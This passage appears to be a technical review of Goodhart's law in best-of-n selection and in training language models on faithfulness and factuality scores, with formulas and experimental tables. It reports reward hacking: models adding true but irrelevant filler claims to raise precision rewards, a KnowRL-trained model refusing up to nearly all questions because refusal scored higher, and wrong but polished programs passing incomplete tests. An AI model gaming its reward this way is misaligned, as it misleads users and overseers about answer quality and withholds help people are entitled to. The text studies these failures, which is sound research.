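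*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that score and quality become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs if the scoring errors follow a power law, an especially heavy-tailed distribution, and their tail is heavier than that of true quality. It reports only a weak effect for normally distributed errors.

Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much depends on the errors being independent of quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. For mediocre outputs, those with a quality between −1 and 1, the errors are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. For all other outputs, the checker is exactly right. The errors therefore have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted outputs approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because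 almost all extreme scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors. The limit is 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because outputs at the top of the mediocre range need smaller errors to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold.

They write that errors in the score do not seem to be independent of quality in practice. The scores of the two reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, and they suggest that this dependence explains why other researchers had seen quality decline under optimisation. The shape of the score distribution is not enough to tell whether optimisation will lower quality, because it does not show which of the highest-scoring outputs are good.

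Independence is also a doubtful assumption for faithfulness checkers. Godbole and Jia found that these checkers often miss unsupported claims that reuse the source's wording, so outputs containing such claims could take many of the top places in a ranking.

Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded scores as a safeguard against heavy-tailed errors in training. In best-of-n, however, bounding a score gives no protection if it keeps the same ranking, because the same outputs win. Most faithfulness checkers report a number between 0 and 1, but that range alone does not protect against these errors. Cutting off scores above a limit would change the selection by creating ties at the top.

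### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of outputs. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the probability of returning output y after selection and P₀(y) is its probability under the original model:

KL = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / P₀(y))

The sum covers all outputs, and the logarithm is natural, so the result is in units called nats. A value of 0 means that selection has changed nothing.

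The density of the winner's quantile gives a formula for best-of-n. An unselected sample has a density of 1 at every quantile, so the ratio inside the logarithm is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u under the winner's density is −1/n, and therefore:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 4.55 for n = 256, so the strength of selection grows slowly with the number of samples.

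*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the checker prefers one of them. With many samples, the program almost always returns the preferred output. This at most doubles that output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats for n = 100 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat, as with long texts.

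Ties also keep the divergence below the bound. Beirami and colleagues calculate that sampling until an output passes a threshold gives a divergence of log(1/w), where w is the share of outputs that pass. With the accept-or-reject checker above, the divergence approaches the same limit as n grows. That limit is 1.08 nats for the question with 30% true answers and 2.15 nats for the one with 2%, which has the worse results.

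The divergence measures how far selection moves the outputs from the original model, whether they get better or worse. A checker that ranked outputs alphabetically would produce as much divergence as a perfect one, if neither gave ties. Beirami and colleagues interpret a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept most of its original abilities, which makes the measure useful for comparing selection with other ways of changing a model's outputs.

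The density n · uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so selecting the highest-scoring of n candidates cannot make any kind of output more than n times as probable. For example, a defect present in 0.5% of samples can appear in at most 2% of the outputs selected from four candidates, however highly the checker scores it.

Beirami and colleagues prove a similar limit for the win rate, which is how often the selected output scores higher than a fresh sample from the model, counting ties as half a win. With n candidates, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), or about 91% for ten candidates, because the fresh sample has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of the group. The alphabetical checker would also reach this limit if its own ranking decided the winner, so a high win rate is not evidence of quality when the same checker selects and judges.

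### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection to a goal.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error. | Truth and error each make up half of the winner's score. |
| Extremal | Selection reaches outputs for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. | A rare defect always gets the top score. |
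| Causal | Someone changes the score, or something connected to it, without improving quality to match. | A program adds a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with its source. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure. | A writer pads a biography with trivial claims to raise its FActScore. |

The accept-or-reject checker is also a regressional case, since the accepted answers include its mistakes. Errors that are largest on bad outputs are closer to extremal failure, because a score that works well for most outputs becomes misleading among the highest-scoring ones. Independent heavy-tailed errors are harder to classify. They fit the definition of regressional failure, but Manheim and Garrabrant model it with normal errors, and heavy tails can eliminate the whole gain. The categories describe how a failure arises, which does not determine how bad it is.

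According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone produces only regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures require someone to intervene, and adversarial ones require another party with its own aims. Drawing more samples from an unchanged model involves neither. Choosing a candidate that happens to contain a misleading sentence is an extremal failure, while adding the same sentence on purpose is a causal one.

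*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "causal" more broadly. In its example, longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. A reward model learns to favour length, and selection then returns longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a regressional or extremal failure, since nobody intervened to change the length. This makes little practical difference, because the 2022 paper also says such cases should look much like regressional failure in experiments.

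The difference between regressional and extremal failure matters more in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to handle, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relation between score and quality changes sharply. A developer can estimate the factor of two in the normal-distribution example from a random sample of labelled outputs, but that sample may contain none of the outputs that get selected when n is large.

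## Experiments that raise the number of samples

In theory, true quality can rise, level off or fall as n grows, so only experiments can show what happens with real models. Such an experiment needs a measure of quality that plays no part in the selection, but it does not need new samples for every n. Once researchers have scored and labelled K candidates for a prompt, they can calculate the average result of drawing any n of them at random. If the candidates are numbered from 1 (lowest score) to K (highest), the chance that candidate j has the highest score among the n drawn is:

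P(j wins) = C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

Suppose a checker scores four candidates and only the two with the middle scores are correct. A candidate chosen at random is correct half the time. The highest-scoring candidate in a random sample of two is also correct half the time, but this falls to a quarter for samples of three and to zero for all four.

### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with the proxies and scored those responses with the gold model.

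As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. This curve fitted the results:

gold score = α · d − β · d², where d = √KL

KL is the divergence log n − (n − 1)/n from the previous section, and a gold score of 0 is the average score of unselected responses. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the loss that eventually exceeds it. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit data with up to 60,000 samples per prompt.

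The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines slowly as n increases, because KL grows with the logarithm of n. If the peak is at n = 64, choosing from 1,000 candidates still gives 87% of the peak gain, and the gain reaches zero only at about 890,000 candidates. The formula predicts unlimited losses, so it must eventually fail for any measure of quality with a lower limit.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and had a smaller β, so selection could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same data did not improve it. A larger generator gained less from selection because its responses were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same n.

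These experiments measure how a proxy reward model's scores diverge from a gold reward model's scores, and a score may diverge from human judgement in a different way. The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the better one, whereas people are inconsistent. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may have shared errors that the experiments could not detect.

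### Code that passes incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used software tests instead of a reward model. For each problem in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, they had models write short programs until one passed the benchmark's standard tests. They then used much more thorough tests to check whether that program was correct.

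When a checker can only pass or reject programs, resampling cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. This share was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Evaluating the programs with the standard tests would have hidden this difference.

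The paper's best-known curves bend downwards after a few attempts, but only when wrong programs are penalised. The researchers' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The values in the table follow from these figures, with one point for a correct program and none for returning nothing.

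| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

More attempts always produce more correct programs here, but later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where 63% of the programs that pass are wrong. In the experiments themselves, with a four-point penalty for each error, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. Whether to keep sampling therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

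### How often more samples backfire

Gui and colleagues tested whether declines occur with reward models used in practice. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline.

When the reward models saw only the answer, accuracy fell with one of them, Tulu 3, as the number of samples (n) rose. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. The researchers then tried replacing the question with the words "Question omitted" and, separately, pairing each answer with the wrong question.

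| What the Tulu reward model saw | Best n | Fall in accuracy from the peak to n = 256 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 64 | 0.5 points | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Answer only | 4 | 6.0 points | 3.2 to 8.8 |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 96 | 0.8 points | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Wrong question and answer | 16 | 1.0 points | −1.4 to 3.4 |

The missing question does not explain the decline, because omitting the question in the third test caused no clear harm. In the answer-only test, the answer also appeared in the chat where the user's message normally goes. That unfamiliar format may have made the reward model's scores less reliable.

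The researchers also analysed public data with 32 responses per prompt. The analysis covered 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, which spanned mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. In six combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six involved MBPP+, the version of MBPP with more thorough tests.

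For one of the six, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. For three others, a single random response was best, and choosing among 32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The evidence for the last two was weaker. The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included documentation.

This is strong evidence that selection does not usually backfire. Code is an important exception, where selection backfired with six of the 13 reward models. The result also depended on which model wrote the responses. With the Eurus reward model, the top-scoring programs were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The public data do not cover more than 32 candidates.

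Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, selecting from 8,192 answers generated by the small model Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-n was still more accurate than a single answer in 10 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, although one of those gains was within the margin of error. Some of the 10 may have been more accurate at a smaller n. The two combinations where best-of-n was less accurate both used OASST, the smallest reward model tested, with 1.4 billion parameters.

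OASST also did badly in Yu, Wu and Block (2026). *From Curiosity to Caution* sampled up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B and found declines on GSM8K with all three reward models tested. One of these, a Skywork model with a billion parameters, had shown no supported decline on GSM8K in Gui's tests. The different generators or the larger n may explain the discrepancy. All three reward models were small, so the results are a warning about weak scorers more than about selection in general.

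### Capping the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling before accuracy falls. Gui and colleagues split the prompts in their public data in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt were less accurate on average than all 32 responses. If so, they found the number of samples, n, that worked best on that half and used it on the other. Otherwise they kept n at 32.

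The cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six problem cases. A softer method, which picks at random but favours higher-ranked responses, did about as well.

The cap requires correctness labels for responses to the same kind of prompt, preferably from the same generator. The spread of the scores needs no labels, but it was a poor guide to where a cap would help. Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good a guide as the accuracy of the top responses, but it needs labels too. Each half of the data held about 8,000 labelled responses. A program can label that many responses for mathematics or code, but people would need a lot of time to check that many summaries against their sources.

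### Penalising unusual candidates

The method of Yu, Wu and Block, called caution, assumes that a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it usually sees. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so the program subtracts the prediction error from the score:

adjusted score = reward − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

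The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, then tested it on that dataset and two others. The table shows accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512, with OASST as the reward model.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
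| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper reports a 15.5% relative improvement in accuracy over the reward model, but this compares caution at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. When both used 512 candidates, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate.

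On the other two datasets, using the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer, was more accurate than combining it with the OASST reward model, so the method was partly compensating for a bad scorer. Some of the gain may also reflect formatting. In the paper's main example, the reward model gave its highest score to a wrong answer that did not follow the requested format, while the penalty favoured a correct answer that did.

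Caution needs no correctness labels to train the predictor, but it does need access to the reward model's internal features and a suitable λ, which depends on how reliable the reward model is. Like selection by agreement, the penalty does not protect against a mistake that the generator often makes, and it can reject an unusual but correct answer.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues change how the program uses the scores. Instead of always returning the highest-scoring candidate, their method picks one at random, with chances that depend on this weight:

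weight = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

Here λ is a cutoff, which the program sets so that the weights average 1, and β controls how cautious the selection is. Suppose five candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With β = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.2 and the chances of selection are 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. With β = 0.08, the cutoff rises to 0.7, so only the top two can be selected, with chances of 25% and 75%.

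The weights limit the damage from scoring errors at any n. If outputs with a certain defect have a weight of 2, they are about twice as common among the selected outputs as among the samples. A defect in 0.5% of samples would then appear in about 1% of selected outputs. Under best-of-256, it would appear in 72% of selected outputs if it always got the top score.

The researchers prove that, for a fixed β, quality never drops below a certain level however large n becomes. They also show that, in the worst case, the method makes better use of an accurate reward model than best-of-n does. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, if the reward model's typical error falls to an eighth, the worst-case loss also falls to an eighth under pessimistic selection, but only to a quarter under best-of-n with the best choice of n.

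The practical gains were smaller. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer, first for best-of-8,192 and then for pessimistic selection.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
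| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so the only clear difference is for OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because the researchers used the best β for it but did not choose the best n for the method it was compared with. The best β depends on the reward model's error, which is normally unknown, so a developer would need labelled examples to set β.

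### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Gui and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

A combination of metrics also did better in human ratings in Kovacs and colleagues' translation experiment. An ensemble that weights its models equally needs no labels, but its models must make different mistakes, and each one adds to the computation needed for scoring.

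### What is known for faithfulness scores

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Faithfulness checkers perform a different task, so they may fail at a different number of samples or in a different way. In the citation experiment, four candidates were enough to inflate the scores.

GopherCite provides the closest thing to a human-judged curve of faithfulness against the number of samples. Selecting from 64 candidates worked best for factual questions, while selecting from 16 worked best for explanations from the version trained with reinforcement learning. An ordinary entailment model might do worse than GopherCite's specially trained reward model.

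The effect of n can also differ when a search builds an answer step by step. With SynCheck, faithfulness fell and then rose as n increased. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a search guided by a checker beats repeated sampling when samples are few but falls behind when there are many, because the checker misjudges some lines of reasoning.

Annotators would not need to judge every candidate to measure such a curve for a faithfulness score. If the program draws 16 candidates at random from a pool of 64, the one it selects is among the pool's eight highest-scoring candidates 91% of the time. Annotators could therefore label those eight and only a small sample of the rest.

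## Training on the faithfulness score

Reranking and filtering leave the model unchanged, so a program has to score outputs again for every new prompt. Training does the scoring in advance. A developer samples outputs for a fixed set of prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The developer can train the model to imitate high-scoring outputs, train it on pairs of better and worse outputs, or use the score as a reward.

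Training also removes a limit on how common a defect can become. Best-of-n makes any kind of output at most n times as probable. But a developer can sample from the trained model and train again, and each round multiplies the limit by n. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten can amount to choosing the best of 100,000. If a defect found in one output per 100,000 always got the top score, and the model learned each selection perfectly, about 63% of outputs would have the defect after the fifth round.

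### Imitating the selected outputs

Wan and colleagues, who developed the lookahead method, used training to cut the cost of selection. Their "teacher" was the summarising model BART with beam search, and it returned whichever of ten candidates had the highest BS-Fact score. They then trained a "student", a copy of BART that had not yet learned to summarise, to minimise this loss:

loss = CE(reference summary) + λ · CE(selected summary)

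CE is cross-entropy, which is lower when the student assigns a higher probability to the text. With λ set to 1, the student learned equally from the human-written summary and the selected one. The student used greedy decoding and took 0.47 seconds per summary, compared with 0.77 for the teacher. A student trained on lookahead summaries took 0.49 seconds instead of 3.

The student can then serve as the next teacher. The table shows five rounds of this on XSum.

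| Model | BS-Fact | DAE (errors) | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 90.15 | 56.33 | 37.98 | 36.46 |
| Student, round 1 | 89.80 | 58.78 | 37.46 | 36.59 |
| Round 2 | 90.16 | 54.01 | 38.10 | 35.95 |
| Round 3 | 90.48 | 50.66 | 38.86 | 35.09 |
| Round 4 | 90.81 | 47.83 | 39.64 | 34.32 |
| Round 5 | 91.11 | 45.85 | 40.39 | 33.60 |

The selection did not use DAE or QuestEval, so the improvement in those scores is better evidence than the rise in BS-Fact. ROUGE-L may have dropped because more faithful summaries tend to overlap less with XSum's references, but the students may also have learned to copy, since BS-Fact rewards closeness to the source's wording. Wan and colleagues did not measure copying in these rounds, and their human ratings covered only the decoding methods. Ranking by the combined score had lowered DAE errors by 12 points, about as much as these rounds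 did, while the share of summaries that human raters judged error-free rose by six points, an estimate that is uncertain.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes training on filtered claims instead of whole outputs. Three open models with about seven billion parameters each generated ten texts on each subject. The researchers filtered the atomic claims in these texts and trained each model on the claims that remained. They compared three filters: MiniCheck with a reference document, random selection, and a probe (a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is supported). They kept the number of claims the same for each filter.

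The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on biographies of people who were not in the training data. MiniCheck was also the judge.

| Training data | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Randomly chosen claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Claims accepted by MiniCheck | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Claims accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

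Training on randomly chosen claims gained 24 points, compared with 40 for claims chosen by MiniCheck, so much of the benefit probably came from writing less. The random choice did carry some information about accuracy, because the number of claims kept for each subject depended on how many the other filters had accepted. Training could therefore make the model write less about subjects on which it was less accurate.

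Choosing training data with the probe beat choosing it with MiniCheck in all nine combinations of model and subject area, by 0.1 to 7.9 points, even though MiniCheck scored the results. Training on a checker's choices was therefore not the best way to raise that checker's own score. The researchers suggest that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to guess, while the probe keeps claims that the model already represents as true.

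### Learning from pairs

In an early example of training on pairs, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used ten short biographies of each of 288 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore and paired every two that had different scores, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss:

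loss = −log σ(β · [log(P(y₊) / P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋) / P₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the higher-scoring biography and y₋ is the lower-scoring one. P is the probability under the model being trained, P₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the probability of y₊ relative to y₋ rises from its value under the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

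Training raised the share of correct facts in Llama 2 7B's biographies of new people from 68.7% to 88.0%. Correct facts per biography rose from 13.5 to 19.3 and wrong ones fell from 6.5 to 2.8, so the gain did not come from writing less. But FActScore was used both to choose the preferred biographies and to count the facts, and it gives trivial claims full credit.

The training may also have made the writing worse. GPT-4 judged the trained model more fluent than an ordinary fine-tuned one in only 33 of 100 comparisons. Tian and colleagues also built pairs from a model's own confidence in its claims, without using Wikipedia. Training on these pairs raised the share of correct facts only to about 79%, but GPT-4 judged the resulting models more fluent in 75 and 80 of 100 comparisons.

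### The score as a reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses the score as a reward during training. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, using the most precise of ten sampled responses to each prompt as examples. The model then wrote four answers to each prompt. The training program scored them, subtracted the group's average from each score, and made the above-average answers more probable. For example, rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 become +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. Each step is a small selection among four answers from a model that earlier selections have already changed.

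The reward has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards claim precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

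The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The relevance weight μ was 0.1 whenever the reward included a relevance term.

| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
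| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Adding a reward for detail improved precision and the number of supported claims, yet the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

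With the relevance term, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the win rate reached 54.4%. A heavier weight on detail produced 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate fell again, to 45.7%.

Under this formula, adding filler claims can increase the total reward. An answer with six supported claims out of ten gets 6/11, or 0.55, from the first term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 16/21, or 0.76. Losing the relevance comparison subtracts only 0.1.

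The 54.4% win rate also depends heavily on two of the six question sets, where it was 65.2% and 59.8%. The other four averaged 50.4%, which fits the researchers' more modest conclusion that helpfulness did not decline.

They also tried DPO, which reached almost the same precision but a win rate of only 37.8%. They chose the DPO pairs by precision, with no relevance term. Reinforcement learning on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so the relevance term accounts for about two thirds of the gap in win rate between reinforcement learning and DPO.

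VeriScore supplied the reward and also measured the final precision, though the final measurement used different models to extract and verify the claims. The researchers did not check the answers by hand because they estimated it would cost about $4 per answer.

### Five methods rebuilt on one model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) is the first independent test of this method, which it calls FactGRPO, and of four others. The researchers first tried to reproduce each method in its original set-up. One of the five was FAITH (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which estimates whether a model knows an answer and uses that estimate in both the prompt and the reward.

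| Method | What it trains on | Result in its original set-up |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Pairs, ranked by claim precision for factual prompts | Beat standard training by 2.6 points on biographies (published: 5.6), but its helpfulness win rate was 37.7% (published: 51.2%) |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that a checker marks as good or bad | The released model gained 2.7 points in F1@100, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
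| KnowRL | A reward for correct short answers and factual reasoning | The released model's higher accuracy reproduced, but it refused 93% of questions |
| FactGRPO | The reward described above | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two datasets (published: 21.2 and 19.5) |
| FAITH | A reward for correctness and estimated knowledge | Precision rose by 0.3 points (published for the comparable version: 1.2) |

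No method reproduced in full. With KnowRL, accuracy on 500 short factual questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. This gain is misleading because the measure excludes questions that the model refuses to answer. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Four of the researchers' training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth, which followed the published recipe more closely, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%.

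The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and ran the same tests. The table shows the results for biographies. The last two columns show VeriScore's results after a language model filtered out irrelevant claims. F1 uses K = 20.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
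| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method produced a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision only because it answered in one very short sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's F1 gain of 0.017 after filtering was statistically significant, but not when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25.

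FAITH's short answers came from the training stage before the reward, in which the model learns to imitate short reference answers from question-answering datasets. That stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving concise answers to factual questions, so a biography is a poor test of the method. The reward may do less than intended, because the uncertainty term in the published formula depends only on the question, so it cannot favour one answer to that question over another.

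In the other methods with a separate imitation stage, most of the change also came from that stage. The preference or reward training that followed changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points.

That may be because the training was so limited. The researchers trained small adapters, which are sets of added weights, instead of the whole model, reduced the training budgets, and ran each method only once. FactGRPO got 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and its average reward barely changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. This run therefore cannot show what happens when a model fully optimises the reward. The study is good evidence that these gains are hard to reproduce on a small budget, but weak evidence against FactGRPO's published results.

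### How much filler the training added

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and presents this as a sign that the model exploited its reward. But the rate ranged from 36% to 46% across all the methods that gave long answers, so FactGRPO was at the low end.

The relevance filter's effect on precision isn't clear evidence of more filler either. On biographies, filtering lowered precision by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and 6.8 for the untrained model. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, it lowered precision by 15.3 points for FactGRPO and 12.7 for the untrained model.

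The experiment does show that the reward favours filler, since biographies with more filler claims got higher rewards on average. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version of the model trained without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term.

Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference in the 400-step runs, but it raised the win rate by 11 points in the original study. The judge preferred the newly trained model's answers only about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to the average reward. Such a small term may need longer training to have an effect.

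### The evidence source and the human audit

VeriScore checks each claim against ten web search results. When the researchers checked the same biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

The ranking of the methods also changed, with FactGRPO and FLAME moving from slightly below the untrained model to above it. FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Changing the evidence therefore mattered more than changing the training method. A model rewarded for claims that Wikipedia supports would also lose credit for many true claims that Wikipedia leaves out.

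Two of the researchers then independently audited 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and the untrained one, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim (Cohen's kappa 0.50), and both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. The accuracy figures given earlier, 97% for claims VeriScore accepted and 65% for those it rejected, come from this audit.

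If these rates held for all claims, about 17 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography would be supported, whereas VeriScore accepted 12. Its precision scores are therefore probably too low. Used as a reward, VeriScore would rarely credit an unsupported claim but would often penalise a supported one. This could train a model to favour facts that are easy to find online.

The filler counts are probably too high, because the annotators confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels on claims, compared with 99% of the "relevant" ones.

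### A cost for every claim

One possible repair is to charge the model for each claim it makes. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, do this in a method called CURE. The model lists its claims with a confidence value for each, and the reward is:

R = Σ (z − ε)

The sum covers all claims, z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is the penalty subtracted for each claim. With the paper's setting of ε = 0.6, a correct claim adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected sum only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be correct. If ε were 0, the model could add doubtful claims without lowering the sum. If ε were 1, even a correct claim would add nothing, and the safest answer would be very short.

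The penalty alone does not discourage filler, because a true but irrelevant claim still earns 0.4. Liu and Wang therefore set the whole reward to −1 if the answer scores too low on relevance, on whether its claims can be checked, or on whether they match the model's reasoning. The relevance judgement covers the whole answer, so an answer that addresses the question could still pass with some filler.

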